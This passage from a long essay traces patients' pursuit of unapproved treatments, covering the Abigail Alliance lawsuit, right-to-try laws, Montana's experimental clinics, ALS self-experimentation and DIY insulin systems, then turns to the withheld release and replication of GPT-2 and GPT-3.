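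A trial judge dismissed the case in 2004, but a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, revived it in May 2006. In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), the panel held that the Alliance had identified a protected interest and told the lower court to examine the FDA's policy, but it didn't order anyone to release a drug. The policy could survive only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test that governments often fail.

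That November the full D.C. Circuit set the panel's ruling aside, and in August 2007 it decided against the Alliance by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, wrote the majority opinion. Under Supreme Court precedent, a right the Constitution doesn't list is fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. The Alliance said the right it claimed met this test, because until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked.

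Griffith replied that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer, starting with a Virginia law of 1736, and that a drug that has just finished Phase I isn't yet known to be safe. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people. Pfizer had recently abandoned a heart drug in a trial of more than 15,000 patients because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on placebo. Griffith also argued that a lack of past regulation doesn't create a right, since speed limits are fairly recent too and nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like.

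The Alliance also argued that the law already lets people take enormous risks to save their own lives, as when someone fights off an attacker. Griffith answered that self-defence covers reasonable force against a known danger, while nobody can tell in advance whether an untested drug will help. Only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Since the right was not fundamental, the FDA needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was enough.

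Judge Judith Rogers argued in dissent that the majority had misdescribed the right at stake. She thought the case concerned a person's right to try to save her own life, which has a long history. The dangers of untested drugs, in her view, belonged to a later stage, when the government would have to justify limiting that right. SCOTUSblog identified this choice of description as the real division in the court. It comes close to deciding the case, because few people would deny that there is a tradition of trying to stay alive, but it's hard to find one of access to unapproved drugs. The majority worried that the broader version could require strict review of any law that got in the way of any treatment, however unlikely it was to work.

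The majority asked whether the patients' argument would also let them force companies to supply drugs. The Alliance hadn't asked for that, and the Due Process Clause restrains the government rather than private firms. If the Alliance had won outright, companies might have been free to sell experimental drugs at a profit, and more of them would probably have done so. Instead, the court told the Alliance to take its case to Congress and the FDA. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2008.

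### Josh Hardy

In early 2014 Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old from Virginia, caught a life-threatening virus while in hospital for cancer treatment. His doctors wanted to give him brincidofovir, an antiviral that Chimerix was testing in adults against a different virus. Chimerix, a company with 55 employees, had supplied the drug for compassionate use until 2012, when the government money for that programme ran out. It had refused every request since then, and it refused Josh's too.

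On 6 March his mother asked for help on Facebook. Four days later, according to Hobson, Chimerix's executives and directors received 15,000 emails and 3,000 phone calls, some of them threatening. The chief executive, Kenneth Moch, argued that helping patients one at a time would delay a drug that could save many more. He also asked how he could say yes to one family and no to all the others.

On 11 March the company announced a new trial, which the FDA had approved in less than 36 hours. Its statement, in Drug Discovery and Development, described a study of 20 patients with no placebo group, in which Josh would be the first to enrol. The trial allowed Chimerix to say it hadn't made an exception to its policy. Moch was out of his job within a month. Josh recovered for a time but died in 2016, aged ten, according to KFF Health News' *Young Boy’s Struggle To Survive Sparked Push For Drugs For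 Terminally Ill*.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, was one of the few people to defend the company in public. He pointed out that Josh was cute, had a puppy and was in a famous hospital whose doctors knew which drugs were coming, and that his parents were young and good on television. His colleague Alison Bateman-House worried about immigrants and others who would find it harder to run such a campaign. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA, Drug Companies Struggle with Compassionate Use Requests* (2014) reported that hundreds of patients soon tried the same tactic. Most of them could not hope for national television coverage, and a campaign does not increase a small company's stock of a drug.

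The objection is weaker in Josh's case than it first looks, because the trial also admitted other patients with the same infection. It had enrolled 200 patients by August 2015. Fewer than 40% of the first 85 had died, compared with death rates of up to 80% in earlier reports, though the trial had no comparison group. These patients also benefited from the campaign, but publicity, rather than any comparison of needs, led Chimerix to study this infection when it did.

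Richard Plotkin, a retired lawyer who had decided to either get Josh the drug or destroy Chimerix, later changed his mind about the tactic. He told Hobson that he also had a duty to the hundreds or thousands of children who might have waited longer for the drug, or never got it, if he had put the company out of business.

Other companies feared becoming the next Chimerix, according to Bateman-House. Some expanded their programmes, and Johnson & Johnson asked an independent committee to advise on requests. In December 2016 Congress required makers of drugs for serious diseases to publish their policies on such requests, but it didn't make them disclose how many they refused.

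### The model bill and the federal Act

Although a company had refused Josh and the FDA had helped him, his story became part of a campaign against the FDA. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian research and litigation group, had written a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would let dying patients with no approved options left request a drug that had passed Phase I directly from its manufacturer. Christina Sandefur of the institute said that such patients shouldn't need a "permission slip" from the agency. By January 2017, 33 states had passed versions of the bill, and by the spring of 2018, 40 had.

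The state laws generally protected doctors from losing their state medical licences, but a state can't suspend federal drug law. In 2016 Ebrahim Delpassand, a Houston cancer specialist, became the first doctor to say openly that he had used a state right-to-try law. He had given an unapproved drug to 78 patients under the Texas law. Senator Ron Johnson, who had introduced a federal bill, said doctors like him were taking a huge risk and the state laws wouldn't be effective until Congress acted.

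Jordan McLinn, a boy from Indianapolis with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, was one of the campaign's best-known patients. He stood beside Indiana's governor, Mike Pence, when Pence signed the state's right-to-try law, and his name is in the title of the federal Act. In late 2016 Jordan was taking an unapproved steroid, which his mother had ordered by post from abroad rather than getting it through the Indiana law. The FDA allowed this, much as it had for AIDS patients in 1988. His mother hoped to get him into an ordinary clinical trial.

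President Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) in May 2018. To qualify, a patient must have a life-threatening disease and give written consent. A doctor must certify that the patient has exhausted the approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug, and the manufacturer can't pay the doctor for certifying this. The drug must have completed Phase I and not be approved for any use. It must also be under FDA review or in a trial meant to win approval, and the company must still be developing it. Expanded access is broader in some respects, since it also covers serious diseases that aren't life-threatening and drugs still in Phase I.

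The Act removes the need for permission from the FDA and an ethics board. It also waives the detailed federal rules on informed consent, though not consent itself. The FDA's *Right to Try* page describes the agency's remaining role as receiving and posting information. Manufacturers still can't charge more than their direct costs. Letting them charge more was the only change the Abigail Alliance had wanted that might have given manufacturers a reason to supply more, and Congress left it out.

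Congress tried to reassure manufacturers. Patients can't sue a manufacturer for harm from a drug it supplies under the Act. The FDA can't count bad results against a drug unless they are critical to judging its safety or the company asks the FDA to use them. But nobody can sue a company for refusing to supply a drug, either. The Senate added that the Act "does not establish a new entitlement". A patient therefore has the right to ask for a drug, but the manufacturer can refuse without giving a reason.

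### How much patients use it

Companies must report their use of the Act to the FDA each year. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 products from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The same product may appear in more than one period, so the total may be lower than 21.

These figures count drugs, not patients. Companies tell the FDA how many people they treated, but the public summary omits the number. It could be large, since a single drug can reach many people. About 35,000 patients received the lung cancer drug Iressa through expanded access before its approval. Still, a year after the Act passed, RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, knew of only two patients who had publicly said they used the law. By comparison, the FDA allowed more than 2,300 single-patient requests under expanded access in 2023 alone.

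Supporters have blamed obstacles that the law left in place. Senator Johnson attributed the state laws' limited effect to the threat that federal law still posed to doctors, and the 2018 Act largely removed that threat for the patients and drugs it covers. The Alliance's older complaint about profits still applies, because a company that can recover only its direct costs gains little from supplying the drug and still has to find staff to do it.

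Critics answer that the laws target the wrong obstacle, because they let patients bypass the FDA but don't oblige companies to supply a drug or insurers to pay for it. Some manufacturers also want a regulator involved, since an outside review gives them a second opinion on the risks and someone to share the blame if the patient dies. In a 2019 government survey that Bodie describes, 19 of 29 companies said on their websites that they would consider individual requests, and 13 of those 19 required a regulator to review them. A patient who bypasses the FDA doesn't meet that requirement, so the law may make these companies less willing to help.

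The critics have the stronger argument. If the FDA had been the main obstacle, companies would have had patients waiting whom they wanted to treat but couldn't, and a fair number of those patients should have appeared once the Act passed. The FDA's summary shows no sign of them. The FDA almost never refuses requests and companies can still refuse them, so removing the FDA from the decision doesn't change much.

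The laws may have helped indirectly by pushing the FDA to make its own route easier. The shorter form, the lighter ethics review and a 2019 help desk for cancer doctors all came after the first state laws. But they also came after Josh Hardy's case, and Congress had separately ordered the change to ethics reviews, so it's hard to say how much the laws contributed. If they did, most of the benefit went to patients who used the FDA's route.

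Bateman-House thinks the movement's main purpose was to undermine the FDA. The movement's supporters might say instead that the agency never had the right to decide. Bodie reports that the Goldwater Institute and some legislators wanted to remove the government from the patient's choice, a goal separate from getting people more drugs. On that view, it doesn't matter that the FDA approves 98.5% of requests, because patients shouldn't have to ask. Better reasons for the FDA's decisions or a fairer appeals procedure wouldn't satisfy someone who rejects its authority to decide.

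The forty state right-to-try laws are weaker evidence that Americans had lost trust in the FDA than they appear, because the bills were easy to vote for. Dying children and their parents spoke in their favour, and the bills cost states almost nothing and required nothing of companies. The 2018 House vote on the federal Act was closer, at 250 to 169, after opponents had warned that the Act would strip patients of protection.

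### Individual therapies and the Montana clinics

The federal Act is a poor fit for a treatment that a laboratory designs for one patient, such as one to correct a rare genetic mutation. The Act applies only after a drug has passed Phase I, and such a treatment may never have enough patients for a Phase I trial. Supporters have therefore promoted a second round of state bills for individualised treatments, known as Right to Try 2.0, which several states have passed. The case against the FDA may be stronger for these treatments, because the hospital or laboratory that designs one usually wants to provide it, and the part of the FDA that deals with gene therapies disallows more requests than the rest of the agency. But states still can't waive federal law.

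Montana has gone further. In 2023 it opened its right-to-try law to people who weren't terminally ill, and in 2025 its legislature considered a bill to license clinics that specialise in experimental treatments. The bill failed in one state House vote, but members revived it and passed it by a single vote, according to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025). The treatments must have completed Phase I but don't need full FDA approval, according to Norton and Chan's *Montana’s Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026). New Hampshire has also passed a law on treatment centres.

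The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) sets a $10,000 application fee. The clinics are plainly meant to make money, since each must spend 2% of its net profits on free experimental treatment for Montana residents or pay the same amount into a fund for health insurance. Unlike the federal Act, this law addresses supply, because it creates businesses that earn more by treating more patients. The same incentive could lead a clinic to sell treatments that don't work.

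The state responded to that danger by requiring clinics to have review boards. Under the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), which took effect on 25 July 2026, a clinic can't treat anyone until its board has at least five members, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data. No member may have a financial interest in the clinic. The board must approve each treatment protocol and publish a yearly report on results and serious side effects, which is more than the FDA publishes about right to try. The clinic must report serious side effects to the state within five days. However, the clinic sets up or hires the board, so a board that rejects too many treatments may not be hired again.

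A Montana clinic that wants another company's experimental drug still needs that company to agree. The company can supply the drug only if the FDA permits it or if the patient and the drug meet the conditions of the 2018 Act. Many of the people Montana hopes to attract wouldn't meet those conditions, because their illnesses aren't life-threatening.

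## Patients who made their own versions: ALS and diabetes

A patient using a right-to-try law still needs a manufacturer willing to supply the drug. Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or type 1 diabetes tried to manage without one. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and patients typically live two to five years after diagnosis. ALS patients tried three treatments before there was good evidence for them, and later trials gave little or no sign that any of them slowed the disease. People with diabetes built working systems that adjust their insulin automatically, and the FDA has since cleared a commercial version.

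### Lithium

In 2008 an Italian group reported that lithium carbonate, a common drug for bipolar disorder, could halt or greatly delay ALS. Their evidence was thin. According to *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?*, they had compared 16 patients taking both lithium and riluzole, the standard ALS drug, with 28 taking riluzole alone.

ALS patients could get lithium because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it isn't approved for. But the patients lacked a quick answer about whether it worked. A member of PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their symptoms and treatments, persuaded others to take lithium under their doctors' supervision and report what happened. Within six months about 160 of them were tracking their decline, their side effects and the lithium levels in their blood.

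Paul Wicks and his colleagues at PatientsLikeMe then analysed the data and published the results in 2011. Swan (2012) reports in *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies* that, of 348 patients who started lithium, 149 took it for at least two months and reported their results, and 78 took it for a year. Wicks's team compared the 149 with 447 patients who had not taken it, three for each lithium user.

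They used an algorithm to choose comparison patients whose disease had followed a similar course, as WBUR's *Patient-Driven Social Network Refutes Study, Publishes Its Own Results* (2011) explains. This mattered because ALS progresses at very different speeds. People well enough to join an experiment may already be declining slowly, and comparing them with the average patient would wrongly attribute their slow decline to lithium.

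Lithium had no effect on ALS. According to WBUR, PatientsLikeMe released its results before any formal follow-up trial had enrolled a patient. Those trials later found no benefit either.

Patients in the study knew they were taking lithium and scored their own condition, and more than half of those who started are missing from the main comparison. Both weaknesses should have made lithium look better than it was, because hopeful patients tend to score themselves generously and people who are getting worse are more likely to give up on a drug. That makes the finding of no benefit more believable than a finding of benefit would have been, although leaving out so many patients could still have hidden some harm.

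In *Video Q&A*, Wicks calls this participant-led research because the patients did the work themselves instead of advising professionals. Like the AIDS patients and doctors who tested inhaled pentamidine, they had replicated the testing of a drug. The drug did not work, but they found that out fairly quickly.

Some ALS patients also used the same methods to get around blinding in randomised trials. They pooled reports of their side effects to work out who was on the placebo, much as people in the AZT trial had taken their capsules to chemists.

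### Sodium chlorite as a stand-in for NP001

NP001 was an experimental ALS drug that its developer, Neuraltus, hoped would slow the disease by reducing inflammation. While it was in a Phase II trial, patients outside the trial used patents and other documents to work out what was in it. They concluded that it contained sodium chlorite, a chemical used in water treatment plants, according to Fierce Biotech's *A DIY clinical study?*. One of them, Ben Harris, told the Wall Street Journal that patients' lives were much shorter than the FDA's approval process.

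The best-known user was Eric Valor, who was 43 and relied on machines to move, talk, eat and breathe. Moisse (2012) reported in *Lou Gehrig's Disease* that Valor was taking sodium chlorite through his feeding tube in his own trial, and that other patients were following his lead.

The patients had probably identified the right ingredient, since UCSF (2022) describes NP001 as a proprietary form of purified chlorite. But trial participants received the purified drug intravenously, and a water-treatment chemical that goes through the gut may not act the same way. Swallowed chlorite can also damage red blood cells.

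Even an exact copy of NP001 would have been a disappointment. In the first of two Phase II trials, patients on the drug declined about as fast as those on placebo. Researchers then noticed that patients on the higher dose who had signs of inflammation in their blood had done surprisingly well. After a second trial, they combined the data from both and suggested that the drug might help people aged 40 to 65 with high levels of inflammation. That may be true, but researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that did well by chance, so only a new trial in such patients could settle it. In 2012, nobody taking sodium chlorite at home could have known whether the drug helped any particular group of patients, or whether they belonged to that group.

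### AMX0035, a drug made from two available ingredients

It was much easier for patients to make their own version of AMX0035, from the company Amylyx. The drug combined sodium phenylbutyrate, a prescription drug for certain liver disorders, with taurursodiol, which people can buy online as a supplement. In CENTAUR, a Phase II trial with 137 participants at 25 sites, two-thirds received the combination and one-third a placebo. The drug modestly slowed participants' decline over 24 weeks.

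Medical Xpress (2022) reported that some patients were already taking both ingredients of AMX0035 by March 2022, before the FDA had decided whether to approve it. Scientific advisers to the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations, a federation of patient groups, had warned in its *Alliance Briefing Note Amylyx AMX0035* that nobody knew how pure the shop-bought versions were or whether taking them separately would have the same effect. The ALS Association, the main American patient charity, conceded in its *AMX0035 FAQ* (2022) that people could get the ingredients and urged them to see a specialist. It also listed the FDA's conditions for importing a drug for personal use, a route that dated from the AIDS crisis.

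Other patients, and some of the same ones, campaigned for approval. ALS groups sent the FDA more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *AMX0035 UPDATE*. Amylyx wanted approval while the usual Phase III trial was still under way. Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* says the company won over a reluctant advisory committee partly by "sort of" promising to withdraw the drug if that trial failed. The FDA approved AMX0035 in September 2022 under the brand name Relyvrio.

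Some patients kept combining the ingredients themselves after approval. Pink Sheet's *Amylyx Relyvrio* reported that Amylyx would explore "all options" in response, and that the company pointed to its strong intellectual property while also promising access. Even after a drug is approved, patients still have a reason to copy it if the official product costs far more than its ingredients or an insurer won't pay for it.

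The Phase III trial, PHOENIX, followed 664 patients for 48 weeks. Its main measure was a 48-point scale of how well patients can speak, move, breathe and look after themselves. Scores fell by an average of 14.98 points on the drug and 15.32 on placebo, according to BioSpace's *Amylyx Sheds More Light on Relyvrio’s Late-Stage Trial Failure in ALS* (2024). If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. The secondary measures showed no benefit either. In April 2024 Amylyx said it would take the drug off the market in the United States and Canada, as NeurologyLive's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals Discontinues AMX0035 After Failing Primary End Point* (2024) reported.

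A 2026 review, *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, suggests that the two trials may have had different results because PHOENIX lasted twice as long and included patients from more countries. CENTAUR's result may well also have been partly luck, a common problem with trials of that size.

Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Lessons From the Withdrawal of the Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Drug AMX0035 (RELYVRIO)* (2024) argued that the FDA had listened to passionate pleas and disregarded doubts about the data. The ALS Association (2024) replied, in effect, that patients had understood the risk, since they had told the FDA they were willing to accept that the drug might not work. That was a reasonable choice for someone with a few years to live, because the drug seemed safe. It was easier to defend because the PHOENIX trial was already running and would show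 whether the drug worked.

People who assembled AMX0035 at home had made the same bet earlier, with less assurance about quality. Their copy may have been quite close to the original, but that would not have helped them, because the original did not work.

### NurOwn, which nobody could make at home

ALS patients campaigned at least as hard for NurOwn, a cell therapy from BrainStorm Cell Therapeutics. Doctors take bone marrow from the patient. Technicians extract stem cells from it, grow them in a laboratory and treat them so that they release substances thought to protect nerve cells. A doctor then injects the cells into the fluid around the patient's spinal cord.

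In the Phase III trial, whose results came out in late 2020, 33% of patients on NurOwn met the target for slower decline, compared with 28% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients petitioned the FDA anyway, and some trial participants said publicly that the treatment had restored abilities they had lost. In September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show NurOwn worked. BrainStorm withdrew its application the next month.

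Patients made their own AMX0035, but no home-made NurOwn seems to have appeared. Both were ALS treatments with weak evidence and determined supporters, whose political campaigns overlapped in time. The clearest difference is that a patient could buy the ingredients of AMX0035, whereas NurOwn required a sterile cell laboratory and a spinal injection. Patients could pay a clinic abroad for stem cells, but they had no assurance that its product resembled NurOwn.

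### Diabetes and "We Are Not Waiting"

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that controls the amount of glucose in the blood. They have to take insulin and judge the dose many times a day. Too little damages the body over the years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acids within a day or so, while too much can make someone unconscious within hours, even during sleep.

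By the early 2010s many patients had an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every few minutes. But the pump didn't respond to the sensor, so the patient had to read the number and decide what to do. A parent at work could not see the readings of a child at school.

In 2013 patients, parents and software developers met at Stanford University and coined the slogan "We Are Not Waiting", according to MedTech Dive. They began with remote monitoring. John Costik, an engineer whose young son had diabetes, worked out how to send readings from his son's glucose sensor to the internet. Other parents helped turn his code into Nightscout, free software that shows the readings on a phone anywhere. This was a cautious first step, because a fault could show a parent the wrong number but could not directly change the child's insulin dose.

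Automating insulin delivery was riskier. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that connected a glucose monitor to an older model of insulin pump, and they published the code and instructions in 2015 (The Hospitalist, 2022). Another parent built a device that linked his daughter's pump to an iPhone. Nate Racklyeft, a software engineer, then wrote Loop, an iPhone app that people were using by 2016.

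Every five minutes, the software in these systems reads the latest glucose level, predicts where it is heading, and adjusts the pump to give more insulin, less or none. Users generally still tell it when they are about to eat. The early versions needed old pumps that accepted commands from other devices. Manufacturers removed this security weakness from later models, so patients hunted for older pumps second-hand.

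The members had several reasons not to wait. No company sold an automated system in the United States until after the FDA approved the first one in September 2016, and until then patients faced the danger of low glucose every night. The members already owned the pumps and sensors. When commercial systems did arrive, manufacturers built the software into their own pumps, so patients could not choose which devices to combine. Howard Look, whose daughter used Loop, told MedTech Dive that it really helped with the daily burden of the disease.

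The FDA also had reason for concern. In May 2019 it warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after someone using one received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. One case is not enough to estimate how common such accidents were, and others could have gone unreported because nobody has to report on these systems.

### What the CREATE trial found

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand of a patient-designed system. The researchers enrolled 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70, and assigned 44 participants to the open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically. The open-source system ran on an Android phone and used a version of the algorithm Lewis had helped to write.

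The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed within the recommended range during the last two weeks of a 24-week trial. It rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the open-source group's advantage at 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more in range each day. Children and adults benefited about equally.

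Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

Participants knew which treatment they had, but a sensor measured the result, so their hopes could not bias it as they can when patients score themselves. Lewis was testing her own invention, though with 16 co-authors and public funding. More seriously, the researchers supplied a modified version of the software with a new pump, and someone who assembles a system alone from second-hand parts may do worse. The trial, with 97 people over six months, was also too small to rule out rare accidents.

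CREATE also did not compare the open-source system with a commercial automated one. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a small crossover trial in which 20 adults using an open-source system got results similar to those people get with commercial ones. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, also found similar results for the two kinds of system in the records of young people in British Columbia, although families who build their own systems may differ in other ways from those who buy one.

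### From Loop to an authorised product

Look had founded a non-profit, Tidepool, in 2013 to make open-source software for people with diabetes. In 2018 it hired some of Loop's developers and set out to get FDA authorisation for a version of Loop. Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the volunteers' source code into the quality-control system it used for regulated products. Two charities gave $6 million.

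Loop's users supplied much of the evidence. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using the app and sent in six months of data. The time their glucose stayed in range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no comparison group, one author worked for Tidepool, and the participants already controlled their glucose better than most patients. Still, it showed the FDA what happened when ordinary people used the software at home. ALS patients taking mixtures of uncertain purity could not have given the agency data as useful.

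Tidepool applied in 2020, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. When Tidepool announced the clearance, it noted that the product was not available. The app was meant to work with pumps from different companies, but no pump on the market was cleared to take instructions from another company's software, so nobody could use it. Two pump makers, Medtronic and Insulet, had helped with development and then dropped out. Like many right-to-try patients, people with diabetes had the regulator's permission but no manufacturer supplying what they needed.

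In 2024 the FDA cleared twiist, an insulin pump from Sequel Med Tech that uses an algorithm based on Tidepool Loop. Sequel launched it in 2025, about nine years after patients started using the original app. In October 2026 the FDA also cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that in a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, the share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 57% to 73%.

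Loop's users had hoped to combine any pump and sensor they liked, but for now Tidepool Loop is sold only as part of other companies' products, most recently twiist. Sequel also plans to offer a second algorithm on the twiist pump, with a US launch in 2027, according to Diabeloop (2026), the French company that makes the algorithm. Look expects the do-it-yourself community to continue alongside the official product.

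The movement probably didn't cause automated insulin dosing to reach the market, because several companies were already working on it. It did produce this particular product, and Tidepool credits FDA staff with helping a first-time applicant through a new approval route. The FDA authorized the product mostly because the patients came with working software and data.

### Why the diabetes systems worked

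The diabetes patients started with a treatment that worked. Insulin had kept people alive since the 1920s, the pumps and sensors came from regulated factories, and only the software connecting them was home-made. The ALS patients were copying a treatment whose benefit was still unproven, so even a good copy might not have helped them.

ALS patients who made their own version of the drug also could not easily tell that it was failing. Someone using Loop gets 288 glucose readings a day, so a bad setting shows up within hours and the user can correct it or switch the system off. Patients on placebo in PHOENIX lost about one point every three weeks on a 48-point scale. A drug that slowed this decline by a quarter would have left them less than four points better off after nearly a year. A single patient cannot distinguish that benefit from a naturally slow case of the disease. People taking bootleg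 ddC for AIDS had the same problem.

Fast feedback alone doesn't make home-made treatment safe. Insulin can kill within hours, faster than any of the ALS treatments were likely to, and patients can't read a screen while they're asleep. The feedback helps only if the software also has limits and alarms, and if someone can respond to the alarms.

The ALS and diabetes patients both shared what they knew, with different results. When one Loop user fixed a fault in the code, everyone else could use the correction. Most of the people involved had diabetes or a relative with it, so they had a strong reason to fix faults quickly. But among ALS patients, sharing a recipe for sodium chlorite spread the idea without improving it. The lithium patients got more out of sharing because they pooled their results and could see that lithium wasn't working, which none of them could have learned alone.

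## GPT-2 to LLaMA: withheld models that were rebuilt or leaked

Loop's users could copy its code for free, but each still needed a pump, a sensor and insulin. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text, needs only a computer powerful enough to run it. Between 2019 and 2023, outsiders rebuilt GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld, and took two years to match its successor, GPT-3. Outsiders also put Meta's LLaMA on file-sharing networks about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. Over the same years, nobody publicly leaked the weights of the leading models that companies kept on their own computers.

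### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model was trained on 8 million web pages and could write a page or more of coherent text, though even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

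OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and make it public. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first, while people discussed the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

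In May OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages. In February it had published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training and the usual measure of a language model's size. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By Commey's count, the full weights came out 264 days after OpenAI first announced the model in February.

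Four universities and research centres studied the larger versions in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, sets out the terms. Partners could use the model only for agreed research and couldn't pass it on. They had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, so that OpenAI could object on safety grounds. Each agreement took extensive negotiation. OpenAI also recognised that every extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely. With only four partners, no leak or hack is known to have happened.

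### The students who rebuilt it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours and €600–800 building a copy of GPT-2, using computing power that Google gives researchers for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

OpenAI staff talked to Leahy for an hour. He wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he found them open and respectful but still intended to publish his copy of GPT-2. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, then changed Leahy's mind. Leahy came to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He didn't release his copy, though he stood by most of his earlier arguments about GPT-2.

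This is close to what Daniels and Sabin hoped a fair process could achieve, since Leahy went along with a decision he still disagreed with. But he gave up little by doing so, because his copy turned out weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. In *Addendum* he also admitted several mistakes in measuring it, such as letting test material mix with the training data.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a better full-size copy in August 2019, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Google again supplied the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and approximated OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended.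 On most of their test texts, the copy predicted words about as well as the original.

Gokaslan and Cohen wanted "to allow others to build on our pretrained model" and to show how easy it was to copy GPT-2. They also argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed that research more than it slowed copying. These reasons were mostly scientific, but the students set out to replicate the model because OpenAI hadn't released it. They had tried several times, without success, to contact OpenAI with technical questions.

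### Whether copying opened the gate

OpenAI took replication into account throughout. In May it released the 355-million-parameter version partly because, it said, many others could already train something similar. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had described the model, and motivated people could rebuild it.

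But copying doesn't seem to have brought the full release forward. When OpenAI published the August version, it already planned to release the largest one within a few months, and Gokaslan and Cohen's copy came out after that. In November OpenAI noted that other groups had since released larger models, but said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release. It also cited finding no strong evidence of misuse, and a survey in which people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

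The lack of misuse doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to wait. Its staff had watched public forums, where the few people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little technical skill. But the staff couldn't see what governments or organised criminals were doing. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Soon no one could withhold GPT-2's capabilities. By June 2024, training a similar model from scratch cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

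### GPT-3 and EleutherAI

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI released no weights and instead offered the model as a paid hosted service with a waiting list. That September it gave an exclusive licence to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders had the equipment to run such a large model, and that hosting would let it cut off people who misused it. The restriction therefore protected OpenAI's business as well as the public, which gave outsiders more reason to doubt the safety argument than with GPT-2.

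Two months after the GPT-3 paper, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to replicate the model in the open. It grew into EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer research group. Stella Biderman, later its director, told the US Senate that the founders felt that not releasing GPT-3 "stifled innovation", especially research into the limitations and biases of such models. Of all those who copied models in this period, the founders came closest to protesting against exclusion itself, though they were also researchers who wanted a model to study.

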